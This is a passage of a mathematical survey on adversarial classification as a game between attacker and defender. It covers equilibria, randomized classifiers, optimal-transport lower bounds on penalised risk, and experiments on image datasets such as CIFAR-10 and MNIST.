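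An attack φ is a best response to a classifier f if it maximises the payoff against f, and f is a best response to φ if it minimises the payoff against φ. The penalty does not depend on f, so the defender minimises the error rate on the attacked data. A pure equilibrium is a pair (f,φ) in which each is a best response to the other and neither side randomises.

It is never a disadvantage to move second, because the second player can tailor the response to what the first has done. Therefore

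sup over φ { inf over f of J(f,φ) } ≤ inf over f { sup over φ of J(f,φ) }.

The attacker commits first on the left, and the defender does on the right. If a pure equilibrium exists, the two values are equal.

### The equilibrium when attacking is free

Suppose λ = 0, so that only the radius limits the attacker. Take the two equally likely classes from earlier, N(1,1) for label 1 and N(−1,1) for label 2, with ε = 0.5. The attacker shifts every label-1 input left by 0.5 and every label-2 input right by 0.5. The attacked classes follow N(0.5,1) and N(−0.5,1), and the best classifier for them still has its boundary at zero. Its error rate is 0.309, and no permitted attack can raise it further with that boundary. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a pure equilibrium.

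Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial because the attacker moves many inputs without adding errors. These moves do remove the defender's reason to change the classifier, because each class moves as a whole and label 1 remains more common everywhere to the right of zero.

Any positive λ removes this equilibrium. The attacker can reach the same error rate by moving only the 15% of inputs that are correctly classified and within 0.5 of the boundary, so any other moves add to the penalty without increasing the error. Once the attacker drops those moves, no label-1 inputs remain between 0 and 0.5. The label-2 inputs in that interval stay because the classifier already misclassifies them. The defender should therefore predict label 2 between 0 and 0.5 and, by symmetry, label 1 between −0.5 and 0. This cuts the error rate to 0.217, but the new classifier has three boundaries, and a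 new attack can raise its error rate to 0.500.

### Why no pure equilibrium exists

Pinot and colleagues' theorem generalises this example. For λ and ε between 0 and 1, neither penalty allows a pure equilibrium. Take any classifier f, and let S be the strip of inputs where f predicts label 1 but predicts something else within a distance of ε. The proof has four steps:

1. By the threshold rule, a best attack moves every label-1 input out of S.
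2. The attack leaves the label-2 inputs in S where they are, because f already gets them wrong.
3. The clean distribution has full support, meaning that each label has positive probability in every open region. After the attack, S therefore contains label-2 inputs but no label-1 inputs.
4. A classifier that is a best response never predicts the less common label throughout a region of positive probability. Since f predicts label 1 on S, it is not a best response to the attack.

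The argument fails if S is empty, a case Pinot and colleagues do not mention. Without an extra assumption to exclude it, the theorem is false. Suppose 90% of inputs have label 1 and both classes follow N(0,1), so full support holds. If the classifier always predicts label 1, moving inputs cannot add errors, so the attacker's best response is to do nothing. Always predicting label 1 is also the best response to the clean data, so these two strategies form a pure equilibrium with an error rate of 0.1.

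Full support is a strong assumption, because it means that any small region of image space could contain a photograph of either class. If the two classes were instead more than 2ε apart, the attacker could not move any image across a boundary midway between them. That boundary and the attack that moves nothing would form an equilibrium with no errors.

Pinot and colleagues conclude from the theorem that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because retraining a classifier to resist one attack always makes it vulnerable to another. They also conclude that an attack designed to work on any classifier is always strictly worse than one designed for a particular classifier. This second conclusion does not quite follow, since the two sides of the inequality above could be equal without either player having a strategy that attains the common value.

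### Mixing two classifiers

A mixture is a probabilistic classifier that picks one of several classifiers at random, with fixed weights, after the attacker has moved. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture has a lower penalised risk.

Let f' be the classifier that predicts label 2 on S and agrees with f everywhere else. The mixture uses f with probability α and f' with probability 1 − α. Under the mass penalty, the mixture beats f whenever max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1. The table shows the most the attacker can get from each kind of input. The omitted inputs have the same value in both columns.

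| Clean input | Value against f | Value against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| label 2, inside S | 1 | α |
| label 2, correctly classified and within ε of S | 1 − λ | α − λ |
| label 1, inside S | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| label 1, beyond S but within ε of it | 0 | 0 |

The mixture sometimes classifies label-2 inputs in S correctly, which f never does. But it also lets the attacker cause an error with probability 1 − α by moving a label-1 input from outside S into S. The condition on α makes this probability too small to justify the penalty for the move.

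In the example with two normal distributions and ε = λ = 0.5, the penalised risk is 0.234 for the boundary at zero and 0.185 for the mixture with α = 0.6. Under the norm penalty, short moves are penalised little, so α has to be larger. If f' changes only the half of the strip nearest the boundary, the theorem requires α to exceed 0.875. Under either penalty, the mixture improves on f only if some label-2 inputs are in S, or are correctly classified and within ε of S.

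In these theorems the attacker can use only maps, but against a fixed classifier this restriction makes no difference.

### An example with one input per class

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, one with label 1 and one with label 2, a distance d apart. The ground cost is distance, and λd = 0.4.

A deterministic classifier that gets both inputs right must have a boundary somewhere between them, at distance a from the label-1 input. If the attacker moves both inputs there, the net gain is

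½(1 − λa) + ½(1 − λ(d − a)) = 1 − λd/2 = 0.8.

A classifier that always predicts label 1 does better. It is always wrong on one input, but no attack can make it wrong on the other, so its penalised risk is 0.5. Any classifier that gets a clean input wrong has a penalised risk of at least 0.5, so no deterministic classifier can improve on this.

Now let the probability of label 1 fall linearly from 0.7 at the label-1 input to 0.3 at the label-2 input, and stay constant beyond them. Without an attack, the chance of an error is 0.3 for both inputs. The probability falls at a rate of 0.4/d, which equals λ, so moving an input a distance r towards the other raises both the chance of an error and the penalty by λr. The attacker gains nothing, and the penalised risk is therefore 0.3.

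With a steeper line, the attacker would gain by moving inputs. If the probability fell from 1 to 0, the clean risk would be zero, but moving each input onto the other would give the attacker 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A flatter line lowers accuracy on clean inputs with no benefit. The flattest line, a constant probability of 0.5, has a risk of 0.5.

This classifier is part of an equilibrium. Moving both inputs to the midpoint is one of the attacker's best responses, since every move between the two inputs leaves the attacker's net gain unchanged. Every classifier then has an error rate of 0.5, because the two labels are equally common at the midpoint and no other input occurs. The defender therefore has no reason to change classifier, and the payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. This attack achieves the same payoff against every classifier, so none can have a penalised risk below 0.3.

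With two labels and distance as the ground cost, the defender never needs class probabilities with a slope steeper than λ. Any probabilistic classifier can be modified by replacing f_1(x) with the lowest value of f_1(x') + λ|x − x'| over all x' and giving label 2 the remaining probability. The new probabilities change by at most λ per unit of distance, so the attacker gains nothing by moving points. For label 1, the new clean loss equals the highest net value the attacker could get before, and for label 2, the loss does not increase. The penalised risk therefore does not increase either, so the defender only has to minimise the clean risk over classifiers with slopes of at most λ.

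The advantage of randomising depends on λd.

| λd | Best deterministic classifier | Best probabilistic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 |

If moves carry no penalty, the attacker can always make the inputs indistinguishable, and randomising does not help the classifier. If λd is at least 2, the penalty for reaching a boundary at the midpoint is too high from either side. Randomising helps between these extremes, most of all at λd = 1.

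The prediction must also stay secret until the attacker has moved. One way to produce the line from 0.7 to 0.3 is to draw a deterministic classifier at random. With probability 0.4, the classifier has a boundary at a random point between the inputs. Otherwise, it always predicts label 1 or always predicts label 2, with equal probability. If the attacker sees the draw before moving, the expected penalised risk is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, which is worse than never randomising.

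Some applications need a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes making several random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. It proves that with enough draws, the vote's adversarial loss is closely related to that of the original classifier. This guarantee does not carry over to a distance penalty. In the two-input example, the vote puts the boundary at the midpoint, which raises the penalised risk from 0.3 to 0.8.

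### Why a fixed radius is different

When the attacker can move each input up to a fixed distance ε without penalty, the defender in the two-input example has no reason to randomise. If the inputs are more than 2ε apart, the attacker cannot move either one across a boundary midway between them. Otherwise, the attacker can move both inputs to the same point, so every classifier has a risk of at least 0.5, and always predicting one label achieves this minimum.

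Pydi and Jog prove a general version for two labels in Euclidean space, whatever the frequencies of the labels. They show that an optimal deterministic classifier exists and forms a pure equilibrium with an attacked distribution. Their attacker moves inputs freely within the radius, as in the trivial equilibrium, and their classifier can divide the space into any measurable regions. They note that their result contrasts sharply with Pinot and colleagues' theorem.

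Randomising cannot help the classifier when the attacker can move each input anywhere within a fixed radius. A probabilistic classifier for two labels is equivalent to drawing a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicting label 1 if f_1(x) exceeds t. The attacker moves each label-1 input to the point within the radius where f_1 is lowest, and each label-2 input to the point where it is highest. These moves are optimal against every threshold, so the risk of the probabilistic classifier is the average of the risks of the threshold classifiers, and at least one of them does no worse than the average. This argument fails under a distance penalty, because a label-1 input has to move further to fall below a low threshold than a high one. The attacker must choose a single destination before the threshold is drawn, and that destination cannot be optimal for every threshold.

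Even with a fixed radius, randomising can help the classifier if there are three labels. In one example, three inputs, one from each class, sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and ε = 1. The attacker can move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, so its risk is 2/3. A probabilistic classifier can lower the risk to 1/2 by giving each label a probability of 1/2 everywhere within reach of its input, which is possible because at most two of these regions overlap at any point. An attacker who commits first can also guarantee a risk of 1/2, but only by splitting each input's mass between the midpoints of the two adjacent sides.

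Randomising can also help a defender who has only a few classifiers to choose from. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a line. Half of the data are at 0 with one label, and the rest are split equally between −1 and 1 with the other label. The attacker can move each input by up to 1, and the defender has two classifiers, with boundaries at −1/2 and 1/2. Under attack, each classifier is wrong on all the data, while an equal mixture is wrong 3/4 of the time. A classifier that always predicts the same label would be wrong only half the time, so the benefit of randomising here comes from the limited choice of classifiers.

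### When an equilibrium exists

Meunier and colleagues prove that if both sides can randomise, it does not matter who commits first. Their theorem covers a fixed radius and any bounded, upper semicontinuous loss, and the defender can randomise over any family of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only have strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal, in which case the equilibrium is approximate. An exact equilibrium exists if the family is finite, or if the set of network weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights. The classification error usually fails this last condition, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a change in the weights brings the boundary onto an input.

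*On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) proves that the penalised game has an exact equilibrium for any number of labels when the defender can choose any probabilistic classifier and the attacker can choose any distribution. The ground cost must be lower semicontinuous, symmetric and zero when an input does not move, and inputs must not be able to move arbitrarily far at a bounded cost. Distance satisfies these conditions, as do both of Pinot and colleagues' penalties if they include the radius. An equilibrium therefore exists in the setting where Pinot and colleagues found none, provided the classifier can be probabilistic and the attacker can split mass.

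Kim (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Classification via the Lens of Optimal Transport*, gives a formula for the equilibrium classifier. It starts from a function g_y for each label, which comes from a dual problem much like the one for transport prices, and sets

f_y(x') = sup { g_y(x) − λc(x,x') } over all clean inputs x with label y.

In the two-input example, g_y is 0.7 at each input, so the probability of label 1 at distance r from the label-1 input is 0.7 − λr, the line found above. The formula is harder to use when c is discontinuous, because g_y may not exist and f_y may not be measurable. García Trillos and colleagues approximate such a cost with continuous ones and show that the resulting classifiers have a measurable limit. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a measurable selection theorem to construct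 classifiers from dual functions for other losses.

With a convex loss, the defender does not need to randomise. Carlier and Sylvestre (2025), in *On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution*, study a two-label classifier that outputs a single real-valued score, with a loss such as the logistic or hinge loss. They prove that some equilibrium has a continuous score if the ground cost is continuous and the input space is compact. For the logistic and hinge losses, the score can also have a bounded slope if the cost does.

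Their proof takes a sequence of scores whose penalised risks approach the minimum. The scores might oscillate increasingly, but the highest net value at each input cannot, because it changes no faster than the ground cost. These values therefore have a continuous limit, which gives an upper and a lower bound on the score. Any continuous score between the bounds is optimal. The argument fails for a fixed-radius cost because that cost is discontinuous, and Carlier and Sylvestre say a continuous optimum cannot be expected there.

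For the logistic loss, they also show that at equilibrium both labels have positive probability wherever attacked inputs occur. In the strip S, by contrast, the attacker leaves only one label. The lack of a pure equilibrium in Pinot and colleagues' game thus depends on the classification error, which jumps at the boundary. But changing the loss also changes the problem, and Meunier and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for classification error under attack.

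### What happened to the mixture experiment

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two neural networks, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They trained the first network adversarially and the second on images altered to fool the first. Under a projected gradient attack that changed no pixel value by more than 0.031, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell only from 0.83 to 0.80.

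The improvement disappeared under a better attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trained new mixtures by the same method and found them less robust than a single network. Pinot and colleagues' projected gradient attack had averaged the two networks' scores, as the literature recommended, and followed the gradient of the resulting loss. The version of projected gradient attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested averages the networks' losses instead. Both versions can move an input in an unhelpful direction. Suppose an input is 0.8 from the boundaries of two equally weighted linear classifiers with equally steep scores, the boundaries are perpendicular, and ε = 1. The gradients used by both versions then point diagonally between the two boundaries. A move of length 1 in that direction gets only 0.71 closer to each boundary, so it fools neither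 classifier. A move straight towards one boundary fools that classifier and halves the accuracy.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, considers the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted. It pushes the input towards each classifier's nearest boundary and keeps the change only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent when no pixel value changes by more than 8/255.

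| Network | Single network, gradient attack | Mixture, gradient attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |

They found the same pattern on three other image datasets and with a limit on Euclidean distance. When they varied the weights and tested each mixture with ARC, accuracy was always highest with all the weight on the adversarially trained network. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a modified ARC that is even more effective when the networks have equal weights.

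The theorem on mixtures did not apply to this experiment, so these results do not contradict it. The attacks had a fixed radius and no penalty on the errors they caused, so λ was 0. The theorem requires 1 − λ < α < 1, which no α satisfies when λ = 0. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so a different mixture might still help, as in the triangle example. Meunier and colleagues trained the networks in a mixture against attacks on the whole mixture and reported an improvement of just over one percentage point. They tested it before ARC existed, so that improvement is uncertain.

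## The lowest penalised risk any classifier can reach

If an attacker can move inputs with different labels to the same point, no classifier can get all of them right. Some penalised risk is therefore unavoidable, such as the 0.3 in the two-input example. The lowest value that any probabilistic classifier can reach is

V_min = inf over f { sup over ν of R(f,ν) − λC(μ,ν) }.

García Trillos and colleagues turn the game into a transport problem in which the attacker merges groups of clean inputs that have different labels. This lets them calculate V_min without searching over classifiers. V_min depends only on the clean distribution, the ground cost and λ, so no classifier can have a lower penalised risk, whatever its architecture or training.

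### If the attacker goes first

If the attacker commits to ν and the defender sees it before choosing a classifier, the defender does best by predicting the most common label at each point. For example, if labels 1, 2 and 3 have masses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at some point, the classifier predicts label 3 there, so it classifies a mass of 0.5 correctly and 0.5 incorrectly.

Let ω be the smallest measure that covers every class, meaning that ω(B) ≥ ν_y(B) for every label y and every region B. At the point in the example, ω has mass 0.5. Its total mass |ω| is the accuracy of the best classifier. The attacker wants the classes to overlap so that |ω| is small, but overlap requires movement. By going first, the attacker can therefore get

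1 − min { |ω| + λ Σ_y C(μ_y,ν_y) }, over all ν and ω such that ω covers every ν_y.

Going first never helps, so V_min is at least this large. García Trillos and colleagues prove that the two values are equal under mild conditions on the ground cost.

They call the minimisation a generalised barycenter problem. The ordinary Wasserstein barycenter is a kind of average, the distribution with the lowest total transport cost from several given distributions. In the generalised problem, the total mass of ω is not fixed, and each class has to cover only part of ω. If the classes do not overlap and λ is very large, the attacker leaves the data in place, |ω| is 1 and V_min is 0. If moves carry no penalty, the attacker sends all the data to one point, and |ω| falls to the frequency of the most common label.

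### Merging groups of inputs

Dividing the overlap into groups makes the attacker's problem easier to solve. At the point with masses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a mass of 0.2 from each label forms groups of three. A further 0.1 from each of labels 2 and 3 forms pairs, and the remaining 0.2 of label 3 forms groups of one. The group masses add up to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is the mass of ω there. The same method works at every point.

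Now take a set A of labels and one clean input x_y for each label in A. The lowest cost of bringing these inputs together is

c_A = min over x' of Σ c(x_y,x'), summed over the labels in A.

If the ground cost is squared distance, the best meeting point is the mean of the inputs. A group with |A| labels causes |A| − 1 errors per unit of mass, because the classifier can get only one of its inputs right. Therefore

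V_min = max Σ_A ∫ (|A| − 1 − λc_A) dπ_A.

Each π_A describes how much mass the attacker puts into each group with label set A, and together the groups must use all the clean mass exactly once. This is called a multimarginal transport problem because a plan can join the distributions of more than two classes. García Trillos and colleagues also rewrite it with a single plan, using a dummy element to fill the empty places in smaller groups, so that standard multimarginal algorithms can solve it.

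A best attack sends every group of inputs to a meeting point, so a finite data set always has a best attack with finitely many destinations. For three labels with 100 inputs each, the possible groups are at most 300 single inputs, 30,000 pairs and 1,000,000 triples. The best attack may leave many of these groups unused, since merging inputs from every label is not always best.

### From the transport problem to a classifier

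The dual problem gives the classifier. For a clean input x with label y, let

g_y(x) = inf { f_y(x') + λc(x,x') } over all x'.

This is 1 minus the highest net value that the input offers the attacker. When a group meets at x', the probabilities f_y(x') add up to at most 1, so every group satisfies

Σ g_y(x_y) ≤ 1 + λc_A, summed over the labels in A.

Conversely, if functions g_y satisfy these inequalities, Kim's formula for the equilibrium classifier turns them into a classifier, with any negative value replaced by 0.

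The classifier's probabilities never add up to more than 1. If they add up to less, the defender can give the remainder to any label without raising the penalised risk, which is at most 1 − Σ_y ∫ g_y dμ_y. García Trillos and colleagues added the 0 to their formula in a correction, because the published version could produce negative probabilities.

Any way of grouping the inputs thus gives a lower bound on V_min, and any functions g_y that satisfy the inequalities give an upper bound. If the bounds are equal, both the attack and the classifier are optimal.

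### Two classes

With two labels, the only groups that cause errors are pairs, so

V_min = max ∫ (1 − λc_12(x_1,x_2)) dπ(x_1,x_2),

where c_12 is the lowest cost of bringing x_1 and x_2 together. The plan π may use no more mass than μ_1 and μ_2 contain, but it can leave some unmatched. This is an optimal partial transport problem, and a best plan matches inputs only where λc_12 is at most 1.

| Ground cost | Lowest cost of merging two inputs a distance d > 0 apart | Merging pays if |
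|---|---|---|
| distance | d | d < 1/λ |
| squared distance | d²/2 | d < √(2/λ) |
| 1 for any move | 1 | λ < 1 |
| 0 up to ε, infinite beyond | 0 if d ≤ 2ε, otherwise infinite | d ≤ 2ε |

In the two-input example, each input has mass 1/2 and λd = 0.4. Matching them gives ½ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, as before.

When the classifier is fixed, the attacker can treat each input separately. Here the attacker has to choose all the pairs of label-1 and label-2 inputs together, because one unit of label-2 mass can cause an error on only one unit of label-1 mass.

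The two normal classes N(1,1) and N(−1,1) show how matching works for continuous distributions. With distance as the ground cost and λ = 1, the mass that the two classes share stays in place and causes an error rate of 0.1587, the same as without an attack. Label 1 has excess mass to the right of zero, and label 2 has the same excess to the left. The attacker matches the excess at x with the excess at −x, a distance of 2x away, for x below 0.5. This adds 0.0098, so V_min is at least 0.1685.

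A classifier achieves exactly this value if it gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 + x for inputs x between −0.5 and 0.5, 0 below that interval and 1 above it. The slope of this probability never exceeds λ, so the attacker gains nothing by moving inputs, and the penalised risk equals the clean error rate of 0.1685. The deterministic classifier with its boundary at zero has a penalised risk of 0.316, nearly half of which is avoidable.

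V_min also limits what classifiers can achieve against a transport budget ρ. For any one classifier, the worst-case error is the minimum over λ of λρ plus the penalised risk. Minimising over classifiers as well gives

lowest worst-case error = min { λρ + V_min(λ) } over all λ ≥ 0, for every ρ > 0.

For the normal classes and a budget of 0.184, setting λ = 1 shows that some probabilistic classifier has a worst-case error of at most 0.353. The classifier with its boundary at zero has a worst-case error of 0.500 for the same budget.

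### Matching within a fixed radius

If the attacker can move each input by up to ε at no cost, it can move two inputs to their midpoint whenever they are at most 2ε apart. V_min is then the largest mass that the attacker can match between the classes using only such pairs, and it does not depend on λ.

Suppose the classes are equally likely, with distributions p_1 and p_2. Let D_ε be the smallest share of p_1 that has to go to partners more than 2ε away when all the mass is matched. Then

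V_min = ½(1 − D_ε).

Bhagoji and colleagues proved this in 2019 for general rules about which changes the attacker may make. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* gives a shorter proof for a fixed radius. It uses Strassen's theorem, the form that Kantorovich duality takes when the cost is 0 for nearby pairs and 1 for all others:

D_ε = sup { p_1(A) − p_2(A^2ε) } over all closed sets A,

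where A^2ε contains every input within 2ε of A. The inputs in A can find partners only in A^2ε. If A contains more of class 1 than A^2ε contains of class 2, at least the difference must go unmatched. According to the theorem, such shortages are the only obstacle to matching.

For example, suppose the label-1 inputs are at 0, 1 and 6, the label-2 inputs are at 0.5, 7 and 10, all six are equally likely, and ε = 0.5. The only label-2 input within 2ε of 0 or 1 is the one at 0.5, so letting A be the inputs at 0 and 1 gives D_ε ≥ 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The attacker can match the other two thirds of each class by pairing 1 with 0.5 and 6 with 7, so D_ε = 1/3 and V_min = ½ × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3.

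The set A also provides a classifier that predicts label 1 within ε of A and label 2 everywhere else. In the example, it predicts label 1 from −0.5 to 1.5. No permitted move changes the correct predictions for the inputs at 0, 1, 7 and 10, so it misclassifies only two of the six inputs. This classifier does not need to randomise because the dual functions in Strassen's theorem take only the values 0 and 1. Under a distance penalty, the dual functions generally take intermediate values, like the probabilities in the two-input example.

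For a finite data set, Bhagoji and colleagues' result is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, which gives the size of the largest matching between two groups of points when only some pairs are compatible.

### Lowest error rates for normal classes

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the fixed-radius problem for two equally likely normal classes with means m and −m and the same covariance. The attacker shifts each class towards the other and then matches inputs that coincide. A linear classifier achieves the same error rate, so both are optimal. If all features have variance 1 and are independent, this error rate is

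V_min = Q(smallest length of m − z), over all permitted shifts z,

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For N(1,1) and N(−1,1) with ε = 0.5, this gives Q(0.5) = 0.309, the value of the equilibrium found earlier.

The result depends heavily on how the attacker's radius measures distance. With one feature whose class means are 1 and −1, an attacker who can change it by up to 0.1 raises the lowest error rate from 0.159 to Q(0.9) = 0.184. With 100 features whose class means are 0.1 and −0.1, the lowest error rate without an attack is again 0.159, but an attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.1 can make the classes identical, so no classifier does better than guessing. Features that are individually weak can be very informative together and still be useless under attack. If a data set has both strong and weak features, the best linear classifier therefore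 changes with the attack radius ε, and resisting a stronger attack lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

The best boundary can also move when the classes differ only in spread. For this case, *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* proposes a matching and a classifier and checks that their bounds agree.

Suppose labels 1 and 2 both follow normal distributions with mean 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively. Without an attack, the best classifier predicts label 2 between −1.36 and 1.36 and has an error rate of 0.339. With ε = 0.5, the formula in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* gives a wider interval of ±2.35, and the lowest error rate rises to 0.455.

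The same paper derives a simpler lower bound from the Wasserstein distance between the classes:

V_min ≥ ½[1 − (W_p(p_1,p_2)/(2ε))^p].

The bound follows from Markov's inequality, because only a limited share of the mass can move further than 2ε if the average cost is low. It is often too loose to be useful. For N(1,1) and N(−1,1), W_1 is 2, so at ε = 0.5 the bound is negative, while the true value is 0.309.

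### Transport costs between the classes

D_ε and W_1(p_1,p_2) are transport costs between the classes, while the attacker's penalty depends on C(μ,ν). The two are linked by c_12, the sum of the ground costs of moving two inputs to a shared point.

In *Monge blunts Bayes*, Cranko, Menon and colleagues (2019) study an attacker who tries to reduce the transport cost between the attacked classes. The cost is the attacker's objective rather than a penalty, and a separate rule limits how the attacker may change inputs. They prove that if the attacked classes are close enough together, no classifier whose scores change gradually can do much better than one that ignores its input. This follows from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, which implies that if a score changes by at most K per unit of distance, its averages over the two attacked classes differ by at most K times the W_1 distance between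 them.

This attacker can succeed without merging any inputs. Suppose the attacker moves two inputs with different labels from a distance d apart to 0.01d apart. An unrestricted classifier can still put a boundary between them, so against such a classifier the attacker would incur the penalty and gain nothing. But if the classifier's score has a maximum slope of K, it can differ by at most 0.01Kd between the two inputs. The result of Cranko and colleagues therefore depends on restricting the classifier, whereas V_min allows every classifier.

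One of Cranko and colleagues' attacks moves every input towards the same fixed point. Moving each input 90% of the way reduces the W_1 distance between the classes by 90%. In a small experiment, they instead searched for changes that brought 100 handwritten 1s and 100 handwritten 3s closer together, with a limit on the total change to each image's pixels. At the highest limit, logistic regression trained on clean digits had a log loss of 0.74 on the attacked digits, compared with 0.03 on clean ones. Training on weakly attacked digits slightly lowered the loss on clean digits, but 200 images are too few to show that this happens in general.

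### Three classes

With three or more labels, the attacker must also decide how many classes to merge at each point. Suppose three inputs, one from each class, each have mass 1/3 and lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side s. The ground cost is squared distance, and λs² = 0.5.

Moving two inputs to their midpoint has a combined cost of s²/2, so each unit of matched mass has a net value of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Moving all three inputs to the centre, s/√3 from each corner, has a combined cost of s², so each unit of mass in such a group has a net value of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

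| Attack | Mass of the merged groups | Attacker's value |
|---|---|---|
| leave everything in place | 0 | 0 |
| merge one pair | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| split each input between its two neighbours | 1/6 for each of three pairs | 0.375 |
| merge all three | 1/3 | 0.5 |

To check that 0.5 is the maximum, suppose g_y = 0.5 at every corner. The sum is 0.5 for a single input, 1 for a pair and 1.5 for all three, and the corresponding limits 1 + λc_A are 1, 1.25 and 1.5. All the inequalities hold, so V_min is at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

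The corresponding classifier gives label y a probability of at least 0.5 − λ|x' − x_y|², or 0 if this is negative. At the centre, each label has a probability of 1/3. At a corner, the minimum is 0.5 for the correct label and 0 for the others, which leaves 0.5 to distribute. If the defender gives it to the correct label, the classifier makes no errors on clean inputs and still has the lowest possible penalised risk. Always predicting the same label gives a penalised risk of 0.667, and predicting the label of the nearest corner gives 0.875.

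V_min can be positive even when no two classes are worth merging on their own, so comparing classes only in pairs can miss the danger. Suppose the ground cost is plain distance and λs = 1.1. Merging a pair then has a net value of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 per unit of mass, but merging all three classes has a net value of 2 − 1.1√3 ≈ 0.095.

V_min also depends on the class frequencies. In the earlier triangle with a fixed radius, where the attacker could move any two inputs to the same point but not all three, V_min was 1/2 for equal masses. García Trillos and colleagues show that it stays at 1/2 as long as no class has more than half the mass. If the masses are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the attacker's best strategy is to merge each smaller class with part of the largest. V_min is then 0.4, and always predicting the most common label achieves it.

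### How trained networks compare

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the fixed-radius bound for the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. From each, they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, measured the Euclidean distance between every pair with different labels, and found the largest matching that used only pairs within 2ε of each other. They then trained networks against projected gradient attacks and tested them on the same data.

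The networks' error rates were higher than the bound, by a gap that grew with the radius and was especially large for CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at radii above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Yet the radius needed to reduce every classifier to guessing was much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets. The difficulty of training robust CIFAR-10 networks therefore does not come from training images of different classes lying too close together. When the radius limited the largest change to any pixel, the classes were so well separated that the bounds gave little information.

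The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because a stronger attack might find more errors in the networks. The experiment also does not show what causes the gap. The networks may be unable to represent the best classifier, training may fail to find it, or both.

García Trillos and colleagues extended the calculation to four classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of images from each, so V_min can be at most 0.75. Their algorithm adds an entropic term that keeps it from finding the best groups exactly, so it gives a lower bound on V_min. For MNIST, this bound rose much more abruptly with the radius when they limited the largest pixel change than when they limited Euclidean distance. For CIFAR-10, the two curves had similar shapes. The number of possible groups grows as n^K for K classes of n images, and they warn that standard algorithms become too slow beyond about four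 classes. Both experiments limited attacks to a fixed radius, so neither measures V_min for a penalty that grows with distance.

A high bound is more informative than a low one. If V_min is 0.3 for some data set, no architecture or training method can give a network a lower penalised risk on that data. If V_min is close to zero, a good classifier exists, but it may be too irregular for a network to learn. On a finite set of images, it may only memorise a region around each one, in which case its low risk does not indicate how well it would classify new images.

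As the two-input example showed, a deterministic network, which always gives the same answer for the same input, may be unable to reach V_min however well it is trained. Under a distance penalty, the gap between its risk and V_min would therefore combine the risk added by not randomising with the risk added by the network's other shortcomings.

García Trillos and colleagues suggest using V_min as a benchmark for robust training and the optimal attack as a source of training examples. The benchmark is sound if the network and the bound use the same data, ground cost and λ. The usefulness of the training examples is more doubtful, because an optimal attack merges inputs with different labels so that the defender can learn little from them. In the two-input example, training on the attacked inputs alone would not favour the optimal classifier over a constant guess.

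## Estimating the penalised risk from a finite sample

Penalised risk is defined for the clean distribution μ, but in practice we have only a sample of n labelled inputs. The sample distribution μ̂ puts mass 1/n on each of them. If a classifier is chosen without looking at the sample, its penalised risk is easy to estimate because it is the mean under μ of the highest net value h(X,Y). For classification error, h lies between 0 and 1, so its average over 10,000 independent test images has a standard error of at most 0.005, however many pixels each image has.

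The lowest achievable value, V_min, is much harder to estimate. V_min(μ̂) is the value for the classifier that does best on the sample, so on average it is at most V_min(μ). The difference can be as large as the risk itself. Suppose the label is a coin toss unrelated to the input, so that V_min(μ) = 0.5, and each input has 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates. Two inputs are then typically about 78 apart. With squared distance as the ground cost and λ = 1, an attacker gains by merging two inputs only if they are within 1.41 of each other. No sample of realistic size contains such a pair, so a classifier that memorises the sample achieves V_min(μ̂) = 0.

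### A jump at the edge of the radius

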